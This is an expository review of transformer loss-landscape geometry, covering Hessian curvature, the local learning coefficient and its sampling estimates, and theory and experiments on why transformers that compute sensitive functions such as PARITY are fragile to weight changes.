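Much of the difference in curvature between the value and query matrices comes from how many times the token vectors enter the calculation. The value matrix multiplies them once. The query matrix affects the output through the attention scores, which are products of two token vectors, and these scores then weight the token vectors again. In the experiments, curvature grew with the square of the vectors' size for the value matrix and with roughly the fifth power for the query matrix, so halving the vectors would divide the first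 by 4 and the second by about 32. Token vectors usually have entries well below 1, so the higher power is smaller. Placing layer normalisation before attention brought the two growth rates much closer together.

When nearly all of a position's attention goes to one token, small changes to the scores hardly alter the softmax's output, so the curvature for the query and key matrices almost vanishes. When Ormaniec and colleagues removed the softmax, the Hessian entries for the query and value matrices became similar in size.

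These measurements come from untrained networks, so they may overstate the differences after training. Zhang and colleagues compared the spectra of different blocks using an index, which was 83 for an untrained GPT-2 and 19 for a pretrained one, although they measured the two on different text. The index was about 0.1 for untrained convolutional networks.

### Directions that change nothing

Moving the parameters in some directions does not change the network's output at all, a property known as degeneracy. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) lists several examples. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every attention score the same. The same kind of rescaling is possible between normalisation gains and the weights they feed, and between the two matrices of an MLP.

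One can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect on the attention scores by adjusting its key matrix. For a head of width 64, this gives 64² = 4,096 independent directions that leave the scores unchanged.

The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each of these directions, but a zero eigenvalue does not guarantee that the loss stays constant. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is always zero. With inputs of size 1, the squared-error loss is a²b². If both weights are zero, every second derivative is zero, so the quadratic approximation predicts no damage from any change. Changing only one weight is harmless, but changing both by t raises the loss by t⁴, which is 0.0001 for t = 0.1 and 16 for t = 2.

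### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure for neural networks that takes degeneracy into account. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum whose loss lies within ε of the loss at the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC,

where c is a constant and the exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In some cases there is also a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. The smaller the LLC, the more slowly the volume shrinks and the more degenerate the minimum. Halving ε divides the volume by 2 to the power of the LLC.

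With one parameter w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so the LLC is ½. With a loss of w⁴ the length is 2ε^¼ and the LLC is ¼. A parameter that has no effect contributes nothing. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give exact values for several simple losses. The table compares the LLC with the Hessian for some losses of two parameters:

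| Loss near the minimum | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 100a² + b² | 200 | 202 | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | 2 | 2 | ½ |
| a⁴ + b⁴ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| a²b⁴ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The local learning coefficient (LLC) does not measure steepness. In the 1,000-parameter example it is 500, because every eigenvalue is positive, however small. If the loss did not depend on the 999 nearly flat directions, the LLC would fall to ½, but the average increase in loss from a random move of length 0.1 would fall only from 0.00055 to 0.0005. A low LLC therefore means that many directions leave the loss unchanged, but the loss can still rise steeply along the others.

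One advantage of the LLC is that it does not depend on how the network's weights are scaled. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that any smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. For example, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix changes the Hessian's eigenvalues but not the LLC.

### Estimating it by sampling

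Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a transformer, so researchers draw random parameter settings near the trained ones and average the rise in loss. They favour settings with low loss by giving each a probability proportional to

exp(−τ × rise in loss − ½γ × squared distance from the trained parameters).

The LLC estimate is τ times the average rise in loss. A large τ keeps the samples close to the minimum loss, and the γ term keeps them close to the trained parameters.

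A single direction with a loss of ½hw² shows why this works. Without the γ term, the samples have variance 1/(τh), so the loss rises by 1/(2τ) on average. Multiplying by τ gives ½, whatever the value of h. For a loss proportional to w⁴, the same calculation gives ¼.

With the γ term included, a quadratic direction contributes ½τh/(τh + γ), which is close to ½ only if h is much larger than γ/τ. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on the choice of γ/τ. In the 1,000-parameter example, where the true LLC is 500, the estimate would be 5.4 with γ/τ = 1 and 495 with γ/τ = 0.0001.

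Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This method starts from the trained parameters and takes many small steps, each combining a move down the slope of the loss, a pull back towards the start and random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 of these chains, each 200 steps long, at every checkpoint of a language model with about 3 million parameters.

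### The LLC during training

This language model had two layers of attention and no MLPs. Plateaus in its estimated LLC divided training into stages, most of which matched changes in what the model could do. In the first 900 steps it learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500 the LLC fell, for reasons that remain unclear, while some heads began to attend to the previous token. By step 17,000 other heads had become induction heads. When a token recurs in a text, these heads look up what followed it earlier and predict the same continuation. Five training runs from different random starts had the same first four stages.

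Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. The model's LLC was still rising after 20,000 steps but fell sharply between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During this fall, many gains in the last normalisation layer went to zero, as did weights in the output matrix, so the output no longer depended on many of the parameters. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports a similar fall in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, as their attention heads specialised.

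The trace and largest eigenvalues of the 50,000-parameter model's Hessian began to fall around step 20,000, when the LLC was still rising. From about step 120,000 they rose again while the LLC kept falling. Late in training, the model was gaining free directions while its steep directions became steeper, so it could become less sensitive to changes in many of its weights but more sensitive to changes in the worst direction.

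In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used the same two-layer design and estimated the LLC of each head by varying its weights while holding all others fixed. The heads' LLCs were similar early in training and then diverged. By the end, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many short token sequences. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher LLCs.

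A model's tolerance to weight changes on one kind of text may not carry over to another. On computer code, changing the weights of the memorising heads in the second layer raised the loss much less than changing those of the induction heads. The two induction heads had almost equal values on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher value on code.

### How far to trust the estimates

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a transformer's loss landscape. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the existing guarantees hold only if the gradient does not grow too fast away from the minimum. Even linear networks violate this condition when they have more than one layer. Their exact LLC is known, however, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to test five sampling methods on models of up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD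 that adapts its step size to each parameter was the most accurate. Good results on linear networks do not prove that the method works on transformers, whose true LLCs are unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of their estimates but not the absolute values.

The definition also assumes that the trained parameters are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. If they are not, and the pull towards the start is too weak, the samples can drift to settings with lower loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the volume of settings that keep the predictions similar, as measured by KL divergence, rather than the volume that keeps the loss low. The trained parameters are then always at a minimum, because the divergence of their predictions from themselves is zero. The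 estimate also depends on the size of the sampling steps. If they are too large, it can explode, and if they are too small, it does not settle.

Ji and colleagues found that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), run with standard settings on Pythia-1B, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Estimates from these samples describe a region far from the trained network, so they are poor evidence about small perturbations. Pulling the weights towards their trained values strongly enough to preserve the predictions made the samples almost independent of the loss.

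They therefore added random noise to one head or MLP at a time and kept only changes that shifted the predictions by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats and accuracy by at most two percentage points. They repeated this for 33 components at 154 checkpoints. With noise of 2.5% of the typical weight size, all 256 random changes met both limits in 99.96% of these cases. The share fell to 88.5% at 10% noise and 52% at 20%. At 2.5% noise, the average damage typically differed from the quadratic prediction by only 0.04%. The quadratic prediction was thus very accurate for small random changes to one component, despite the degeneracy.

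Curvature was much less useful for predicting the effect of removing whole components. The eight heads in the model's first layer partly substitute for one another, and removing all of them did far more damage than the eight separate removals added together. Over training, changes in the heads' summed curvature had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed damage from separate removals, but only 0.03 with changes in the damage from removing all eight at once.

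## Why are transformers that compute input-sensitive functions so fragile?

Some steep directions come from a transformer's design, and others from the function it computes. If flipping any one bit of a long input must change the answer, the network has to magnify very small differences between its activations. Small changes to the weights can then swamp those differences. Hahn and Rofin developed this idea into a theory, with proofs for very long inputs and experiments on short ones.

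### Average sensitivity

Consider a function f that turns a string x of n bits into a number. Hahn and Rofin write each bit as +1 or −1, and here +1 stands for a one and −1 for a zero. Let xⁱ be the string x with bit i flipped. The sensitivity of f at x is

s(x, f) = ¼ Σᵢ (f(x) − f(xⁱ))².

If f outputs only +1 or −1, each flip that changes the output adds ¼ × 2² = 1 to the sum, so the sensitivity s(x, f) is the number of such flips. The average sensitivity, asₙ(f), is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2ⁿ strings. Hahn and Rofin illustrate it with four functions.

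PARITY computes whether an n-bit string has an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so PARITY's average sensitivity is n, the highest possible.

MAJORITY outputs +1 if more than half of the bits are ones and −1 otherwise. In a 101-bit string, flipping one bit can change the output only if the string has 50 or 51 ones, which is true of about 16% of strings. In those strings, flipping any of the 51 bits in the majority changes the output. The average sensitivity is therefore about 0.16 × 51, or 8, and it grows in proportion to √n as the string length n increases.

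FIRST outputs only the first bit, so its average sensitivity is 1 at any length. MEAN outputs the average of the bits. Flipping one bit changes that average by 2/n, which contributes ¼ × (2/n)² = 1/n² to the sensitivity, so the n possible flips give a total of 1/n.

A highly sensitive function can still have a short description. Hahn and Rofin show that PARITY can be computed with two nested majority votes. The number of ones is odd exactly when, for more than half of the positions holding a one, more than half of all the ones appear at or before that position. Each vote contributes a factor of about √n to the average sensitivity, and the two factors multiply to n.

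### How attention dilutes a single bit

Attention averages over positions, and in a long string of n positions each one usually gets a small share. If every attention score lies between −A and A, no share can exceed e²ᴬ/n. For A = 2 and n = 1,000, the largest possible share is 5.5%.

Without layer normalisation, flipping one input bit changes a transformer's output at any other position by at most K/n, where n is the input length and K depends on the weights but not on n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) starts from Michael Hahn's earlier proof of this bound. Flipping a bit changes the vector at its own position by a fixed amount, but attention reduces that change to order 1/n at other positions. An MLP with bounded weights can multiply the change by no more than a constant. The next attention layer then averages one large change, at the position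 of the flipped bit, with many changes of order 1/n, so the result is again of order 1/n.

The bits at other positions therefore contribute at most ¼ × n × (K/n)² = K²/(4n) to the sensitivity, a bound that shrinks as the string gets longer. Computing PARITY requires the sensitivity to grow in proportion to n.

Chiang and Cholak solved the problem for FIRST by multiplying the attention scores by log n. If the first position's score is higher than the others by log n, the softmax gives that position n times as much weight as any other, which is about half of the total at any length. This doesn't work for PARITY, because the answer depends on all n bits and they can't all have a large weight when the weights add up to one.

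### How layer normalisation restores it

Layer normalisation multiplies the differences between a vector's entries by 1/√(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant. Hahn and Rofin calculate the layer-norm blowup for an input by taking the largest such factor across positions in each layer, adding 1 for technical reasons, and multiplying the results over all layers.

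Suppose half of a vector's entries are 0.005 and the other half are −0.005, and flipping one input bit reverses every sign. Each entry then moves by 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.005, so layer normalisation with ε = 0 multiplies every entry by 200, giving +1 and −1. The flip now moves each entry by 2, which is the change in output that PARITY requires.

Now suppose that noise in the weights adds a random number to each entry, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and no relation to the original pattern. The total spread becomes √(0.005² + 0.05²), or about 0.05. The magnification falls from 200 to about 20, and flipping the bit moves each entry by only 0.2. If the original spread had been 1, the same noise would have reduced the magnification by only about 0.1%. The network is fragile because it relies on dividing by a very small number, which almost any disturbance makes larger.

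In practice ε is above zero, which limits the effect. Chiang and Cholak trained their models with ε = 0.00001, so one layer normalisation could multiply differences by at most 316.

### Large weights or large blowup

Corollary 5 in Hahn and Rofin's paper relates a function's average sensitivity to the weights and the blowup. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer that computes f,

C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ asₙ(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

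where E stands for the average over all strings of length n. The number C depends on the network's weights. It grows with the size of the weight matrices and positional encodings, and exponentially with the query and key matrices in every layer after the first. The inequality holds for any ε, including zero.

For PARITY, the main term on the right is √(n / log n), which is about 4.7 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000, so either the weights or the blowup must grow as strings get longer. For MAJORITY the main term is about 0.8/√(log n), and for FIRST it is 1/√(n log n). Both shrink with length, so the corollary does not imply that the weights or the blowup must grow in networks that compute these functions.

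Some strings are harder than the average. When a string is almost evenly split between ones and zeros, flipping any one of about half its bits can change the result of MAJORITY. Theorem 4, a version of the bound for individual strings, implies that if the weights stay the same size, the blowup must grow roughly as n^¼ on such strings or on strings one flip away.

C does not depend on the query and key matrices of the first layer, so the log n scaling that helps with FIRST does not distort the bound. These matrices can be left out only because the result is about typical strings. Hahn and Rofin give the example of a first layer that attends strongly to any 1 in the input. In a string of all 0s, flipping any bit would draw nearly all the attention to that bit, so every bit matters. But almost all random strings contain many 1s and many 0s, so no single flip can have such an effect on them.

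### A lower bound on sharpness

Theorem 6 connects sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the weights. It concerns average-direction sharpness as Hahn and Rofin measure it, by the squared change in the output. Here S(ρ, n) is the mean over all strings of length n and all weight changes of total length ρ. For a transformer with L layers and vectors of width d,

lim_{ρ→0} liminf_{n→∞} S(ρ, n) ≥ liminf_{n→∞} asₙ / (2n) − L·e^(−Ω(d)).

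The liminf is the ordinary limit where one exists, and otherwise the lowest value that the sequence keeps approaching. Ω(d) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to d, so the last term is tiny for wide networks. The theorem assumes that d is greater than 12L, the network uses layer normalisation, and its output lies between −1 and +1 for every string. The perturbation leaves the positional encodings unchanged. If the output is always exactly −1 or +1, the 2 in the denominator disappears.

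For a wide network that computes PARITY, the lower bound is therefore close to 1. A network that always outputs 0 has the same mean squared error on PARITY, so the perturbed network is no better than one that ignores its input.

The first of the proof's three steps concerns the biases, the numbers that the network adds just before each layer normalisation. Noise in the biases shifts the vector being normalised in a random direction. Layer normalisation can still magnify the shifted vector extremely only if it lands very close to a vector whose entries are all equal. In d dimensions, the chance of landing within a small distance r of such a vector is proportional to r^(d−1), which is tiny when d is large.

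Next, Hahn and Rofin add up these chances over all positions, for a string and all n of its neighbours. The total is still small, so the blowup is moderate on all of these strings at once. The perturbed network's sensitivity is then at most of order n^(½ + 6L/d), apart from a logarithmic factor. This bound grows more slowly than n only if d exceeds 12L, which explains the width condition. For a two-layer network of width 128, the exponent is 0.59.

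A function whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than the string length n is almost uncorrelated with PARITY on long strings. If both functions have outputs between −1 and +1, their correlation is at most the square root of the ratio of the function's average sensitivity to n. The perturbed network's average sensitivity grows no faster than n^0.59, so this bound tends to zero and its output contains almost no information about the parity of a long string.

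### Long inputs first, small changes second

Theorem 6 holds the size of the perturbation fixed while the strings grow without limit, and only then lets the perturbation shrink. This order matters because, for a fixed length, the output normally varies continuously with the weights, so a small enough change has almost no effect. The theorem therefore does not imply that every tiny change ruins a network that works on, say, 30 bits.

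An invented formula shows how much the order of the limits can matter. Suppose the sharpness were nρ²/(1 + nρ²). With ρ fixed at 0.01, it would rise from 0.01 for 100 bits to 0.99 for a million bits, and approach 1 as n grew further. It would instead fall to zero if n stayed at 100 and ρ shrank. A perturbation of any fixed size would therefore make the network fail on long enough inputs, even though a small enough perturbation would be harmless at any fixed length.

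At a fixed length, the mean squared change is proportional to ρ² for small ρ. If this change approaches 1 for long strings however small ρ is, the coefficient of ρ² must grow without bound as strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin conclude that the Hessian of the squared error at a solution for PARITY has entries that grow without bound.

### A hand-built transformer for PARITY

Chiang and Cholak had already observed this kind of fragility in a transformer whose weights they chose by hand. It has two layers with two attention heads each, and it computes PARITY for strings of any length.

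Let k be the number of ones and n the number of positions, including a special token at the start where the network produces its answer. One head in the first layer averages over all positions to get k/n. At each position i, the MLP compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the positional encoding, and outputs 1/n if i equals k and zero otherwise. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

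The network got every string right in tests on lengths up to 1,000, but attention shrinks its final score as strings get longer. When the number of positions, n, is even, the score is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads prefer odd or even positions. With c = 1 and n = 100, the score is about 0.00015, and the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. Layer normalisation with ε = 0 magnifies the score to a fixed size, so this probability can be brought as close to 1 as desired at any length. With ε above zero, the loss still rises as strings get longer.

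The weight in the first value matrix that produces k/n should be 1. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent could hardly have recovered the correct value after even a small change.

The construction explains the oscillation. If the weight is 1 + δ, the network marks position (1 + δ)k instead of k. For a string with 500 ones, δ = 0.002 moves the mark to position 501, which is odd, so the answer is wrong. With δ = 0.004, the mark moves to position 502 and the answer is right again. In a longer string, a smaller error is enough to move the mark by one position.

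This failure differs from the one in Theorem 6, because an error in the count can reverse the answer without reducing the magnification. The hand-built network is vulnerable to both. It relies on layer normalisation to enlarge its score of 0.00015, so noise of 0.001 in the preceding biases would overwhelm that score.

Lintilhac and Shaikh combine Chiang and Cholak's observation with evidence that transformers can solve PARITY by storing the alternation between even and odd in an MLP. They argue that such solutions need larger weights and have a larger Hessian, because the MLP has to approximate an oscillating function. If the MLP receives k/n and must output +1 or −1, its output has to change by 2 whenever its input changes by 1/n. The average slope between neighbouring counts is therefore 2n, which is 200 for a string of 100 bits.

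### PARITY without layer normalisation

The hand-built network's positional encoding, i/n, is unusual because it depends on the length of the whole string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer design that avoids this dependence. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, then constructed a four-layer transformer that overcomes dilution with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalisation. It also works with causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models.

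This is consistent with Corollary 5 because the positional encodings in the new design grow with position, and C grows with them. One part of the encoding is the tenth power of the position, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. With numbers this large, attention scores can differ enough for the softmax to put nearly all its weight on one position, so the 1/n dilution no longer applies.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not test how well this network tolerates changes to its weights, but it is probably fragile too. Like the hand-built network, it finds the position whose number equals a count of ones and checks whether that position is even or odd. An error that shifts its attention by one position would reverse the result.

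They also proved that a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation has an average sensitivity of at most about √n, up to logarithmic factors, whatever its weights and positional encodings. MAJORITY reaches this limit, but PARITY is far above it, so such a transformer cannot compute PARITY.

### Sharpness in trained transformers

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on each of the four functions, with a separate network for each string length from 4 to 30 bits. The networks had two layers, two attention heads per layer and a width of 128. They trained each network for 10,000 steps from ten random starts and discarded runs whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001, because the theory concerns networks that do compute the function.

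They then measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every weight except the positional encodings. As in the theorem, the size of the perturbation stayed fixed as the strings got longer. The table gives the slope of a line fitted to sharpness against string length, alongside the average sensitivity at 30 bits, calculated from the definition.

| Function | Average sensitivity at 30 bits | Change in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation of sharpness with length |
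|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 30 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 4.3 | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | 0.03 | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

Only PARITY's sharpness rose steeply, reaching about 1 at 30 bits, so the noise did as much damage as replacing the output with a constant 0. The increase for MAJORITY was clear but 28 times smaller. Theorem 6 does not require any increase for MAJORITY, but it allows one because it gives only a lower bound.

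The evidence for PARITY only covers strings of up to 30 bits, because Hahn and Rofin could not train comparable networks on longer ones. They did train networks of width 4 on longer strings for MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN. Sharpness again rose with length for MAJORITY but hardly changed for the other two. These networks are too narrow to meet the theorem's condition on width.

Hahn and Rofin also tested the trade-off in Corollary 5. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights during training) to produce networks with different combinations of weight size and blowup. Because C depends exponentially on some of the weights, they compared the size of the weights with the logarithm of the blowup. Networks with smaller weights had larger blowup for all four functions. For PARITY, the relationship at 5 bits resembled that of the other functions, but at 10,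 15 and 20 bits a network with the same blowup needed larger weights.

The shift with length is more informative than the trade-off itself, which can arise for any function. Halving all the weights that feed a layer normalisation also halves the spread of its input. The normalisation then magnifies twice as much and, if ε is negligible, the output stays the same. A large blowup alone therefore does not prove that the function is sensitive, although it does mean that noise of a given absolute size can do more damage.

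### Writing out intermediate steps

The difficulty largely disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate results (a scratchpad, or chain of thought). To compute PARITY, it writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new result depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next bit of the string, so the sensitivity of each step is at most 2, however long the string is.

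Theorem 7 extends this to any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. If the transformer writes down each state, the next state depends only on the current state and symbol. Encoding that pair takes the same number of bits however long the input is, so the sensitivity of each step stays bounded.

This removes the reason the network has to be sharp, but it does not prove that the network will be flat, because Theorem 6 gives no useful lower bound when sensitivity is bounded. Hahn and Rofin therefore tested whether it is flat by training a transformer of width 32 with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. Sharpness stayed low up to about 300 bits, ten times the maximum length in the one-pass experiment, with no clear upward trend. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention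 Transformers* (2025) cites this result to explain why chain of thought helps with PARITY even though a transformer can, in principle, compute it in one pass.

Low sensitivity makes each step easier to compute reliably, but a long calculation can still be less reliable than its individual steps because it has more chances to go wrong. Suppose a change to the weights makes each step wrong with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and each error reverses all later results until another error reverses them back. After 300 steps, the final answer would be wrong about 23% of the time.

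### What the theory covers, and later extensions

Hahn and Rofin's proofs apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and to functions with a single output. They do not show whether the same limits hold for most language models, which use causal attention and produce an output at every position. PARITY is hard for causal models too, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, where small causal transformers could not fit even their training data on it. They also note that the theory is limited to functions of uniformly random bits, which excludes ordinary text. The theorems describe the loss landscape, so they are not enough on their own to predict which functions training will find.

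A more serious qualification comes from *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, including Hahn, 2026), which treats ε = 0 and ε > 0 separately. It proves that when ε > 0 and the weights stay within fixed bounds, moving the weights by a distance ρ changes the output by at most a constant times ρ, for strings of any length. This seems at first to contradict Theorem 6, under which even tiny changes eventually do great damage.

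The two results are compatible because a network with ε above zero cannot keep computing PARITY as strings get longer. Its magnification has an upper limit, so dilution outweighs it on long enough strings, and flipping a bit changes the output by an amount of order 1/n. Average sensitivity divided by n then tends to zero, as does the lower bound in Theorem 6. Kövér and colleagues show that no such network can compute a function that depends on its input, even FIRST, at every length with a fixed margin between its two answers.

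For a fixed network, Theorem 6 is thus informative only when ε is zero, but practical networks use a small positive ε. This makes little difference at 30 bits, because a few layer normalisations with ε = 0.00001 can magnify differences enormously, and the constant that limits the effect of a weight change can be just as large. The theory describes a mechanism that operates in real networks over moderate lengths, but its infinite-length limit does not strictly apply to them.

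For ε = 0, Kövér and colleagues strengthen the original result. They count the strings on which no single bit flip changes the answer, instead of measuring average sensitivity. They prove that if a transformer is wide enough relative to its depth and its weights are random, it almost surely has many such strings at every sufficiently large length. PARITY and FIRST have none, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The weight settings that compute either function at all lengths therefore have zero volume. A random change to such a setting, however small, almost surely produces a network that fails on sufficiently long strings.

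The average sensitivity of FIRST is only 1, so Theorem 6 does not predict this. The result does not apply to MAJORITY because, in most strings, one bit value outnumbers the other by enough that no single flip changes the output. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the parameter settings that compute MAJORITY have positive volume, but they have not proved this.

These failures may only appear at lengths far beyond those in the experiments. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. Their theorem guarantees at least n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5) strings on which no bit flip changes the output, once the string length n is large enough. For two layers and a width of 128, that is n^26.75, which exceeds the total number of strings, 2ⁿ, until n passes about 200. The guarantee cannot hold at shorter lengths, and the theorem does not specify how much longer the strings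 must be.

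## Does this fragility decide which functions transformers learn?

Transformers with random weights almost always compute functions of low sensitivity, and trained transformers also tend to compute such functions when several functions fit their training data. For long inputs, theorems explain the low sensitivity of random transformers by the fragility of sensitive functions. Extending this explanation to trained models requires an assumption about training that nobody has proved for transformers.

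### The argument from volume

Many different parameter settings can make a network compute the same function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from each setting to its function. If the weights are drawn uniformly at random, the chance of getting a given function is the share of parameter space that produces it. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) offers the intuition that a function has a smaller share when the weights must meet more conditions to produce it.

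Fragility is one reason a function may fill little of parameter space. If only one random point in a thousand computes a function in every small region, that function fills a thousandth of the whole space, however many separate solutions it has. In proving Theorem 6, Hahn and Rofin similarly show that around any parameter setting, nearly all random changes produce a network whose sensitivity on long strings is far below that of PARITY. Highly sensitive functions therefore fill little volume, and random initialisation rarely lands on one.

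Those steps are proved, but the argument also assumes that gradient-based training from a random start favours large or flat regions among all the parameter settings that fit the data. Hahn and Rofin cite evidence that such training tends to find flatter minima, but they do not prove it for transformers. Lintilhac and Shaikh likewise derive their guarantee for an idealised learner that finds solutions with low sharpness and small weights.

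If the assumption holds, it also affects the transformer's behaviour on new data. Hahn and Rofin show that, averaged over random training sets, their lower bound also applies to sharpness measured only on the training strings. For long strings, a flat minimum of the training loss therefore limits the function's sensitivity across all inputs, even if no two training strings differ by just one bit.

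### Sensitivity profiles

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured the sensitivity of random transformers and random LSTMs, an older network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. When they drew the weights uniformly, transformers were much more concentrated at very low sensitivity than LSTMs. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the average was lower for transformers.

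Kövér and colleagues replace the average with a sensitivity profile, which lists how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have 1, and so on. The table shows the profiles of four functions of three bits.

| Function | Sensitivity 0 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| MAJORITY | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| FIRST | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
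| Are the first two bits both 1? | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last two functions have the same average, but only FIRST has no strings of sensitivity 0. The theorem by Kövér and colleagues therefore applies to FIRST but not to the other function.

The proof starts with one long string of n bits and one small cube of parameter settings. As in the proof of Theorem 6, layer normalisation magnifies differences only moderately at nearly all of these settings. At those settings, the total magnification grows slightly more slowly than √n, both for the string and for every string that differs from it by one bit. Flipping a bit changes the output by at most a constant times the product of the two strings' magnifications, divided by n. That product grows more slowly than n, so the bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

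Kövér and colleagues also require a fixed margin, ξ. The output must be at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, so a flip that changes the answer must move the output by at least 2ξ. No flip can do that on a long enough string. Since small cubes can cover the whole parameter space, the result holds for randomly chosen parameters. The probabilities of an exception at each length have a finite sum, so with probability 1, exceptions occur at only finitely many lengths.

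### What "unlearnable" means

Kövér and colleagues prove a theorem about randomly drawn weights. It does not involve learning, although they call PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs. In the theorem, a network fails at a given length if it gives a wrong answer or too small a margin on even one string.

The theorem covers weights drawn either uniformly from a bounded region or from some Gaussian distributions. For M parameters, the Gaussian proof uses a variance of 1/(20M). With a million parameters, that is a standard deviation of about 0.0002, far smaller than those used in practice.

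The proof appears to imply a stronger result than the theorem. For any given long string, nearly every setting gives a network whose answer no flip can change, so nearly every setting has this property on nearly all long strings. Such a network is right only about half the time on FIRST, as on PARITY.

It also has too few sensitive strings to compute MAJORITY, whose share of sensitive strings shrinks only as 1/√n. At least for wide networks, this casts doubt on the conjecture by Kövér and colleagues that MAJORITY fills a positive volume of parameter space. To compute MAJORITY at every length, a network needs a threshold of exactly one half, which random weights would almost never produce.

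### Random and trained networks at 100 bits

Kövér and colleagues tested 500 random transformers for each of four ways of drawing the weights, using 100-bit strings. The vast majority of strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it. By contrast, a function chosen at random from all Boolean functions on 100 bits has an average sensitivity of about 50, and only about a 63% chance of having any string of sensitivity 0. However, the networks used a small positive ε in layer normalisation, so the experiment does not directly test the theorem, which assumes ε = 0.

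They also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits. Every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned the function perfectly, while the models trained on PARITY never reached the correct profile. The theorem puts FIRST and PARITY in the same class, so zero volume in the limit of long strings poorly predicts what transformers learn at 100 bits. Average sensitivity, which is 1 for FIRST and 100 for PARITY, predicts this better.

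### Does training follow volume?

If training drew random weights until it found some that fitted the data, it could never learn a function that random weights never produce. Kövér and colleagues use this reasoning to connect their theorem to training, but they acknowledge that real training works differently.

According to the related volume hypothesis, among parameter settings with low training loss, those that generalise well fill far more of parameter space than those that do not. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because they are common. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that earlier tests gave conflicting results. With up to 32 training examples, networks found by random sampling generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent, while a study with more data supported the hypothesis.

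Pakman and colleagues studied the cases in between, using small convolutional image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. For training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, they estimated how many of the weight settings that fit every training image reach each level of test accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage over a typical fitting setting generally shrank as the training set grew.

Architecture also affects how well random sampling generalises. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a much simpler model than a transformer. They proved that random sampling generalises better as the network gets deeper. As the network gets wider, random sampling generalises worse, and eventually worse than gradient descent. Neither study used transformers, so the crucial assumption remains untested for them.

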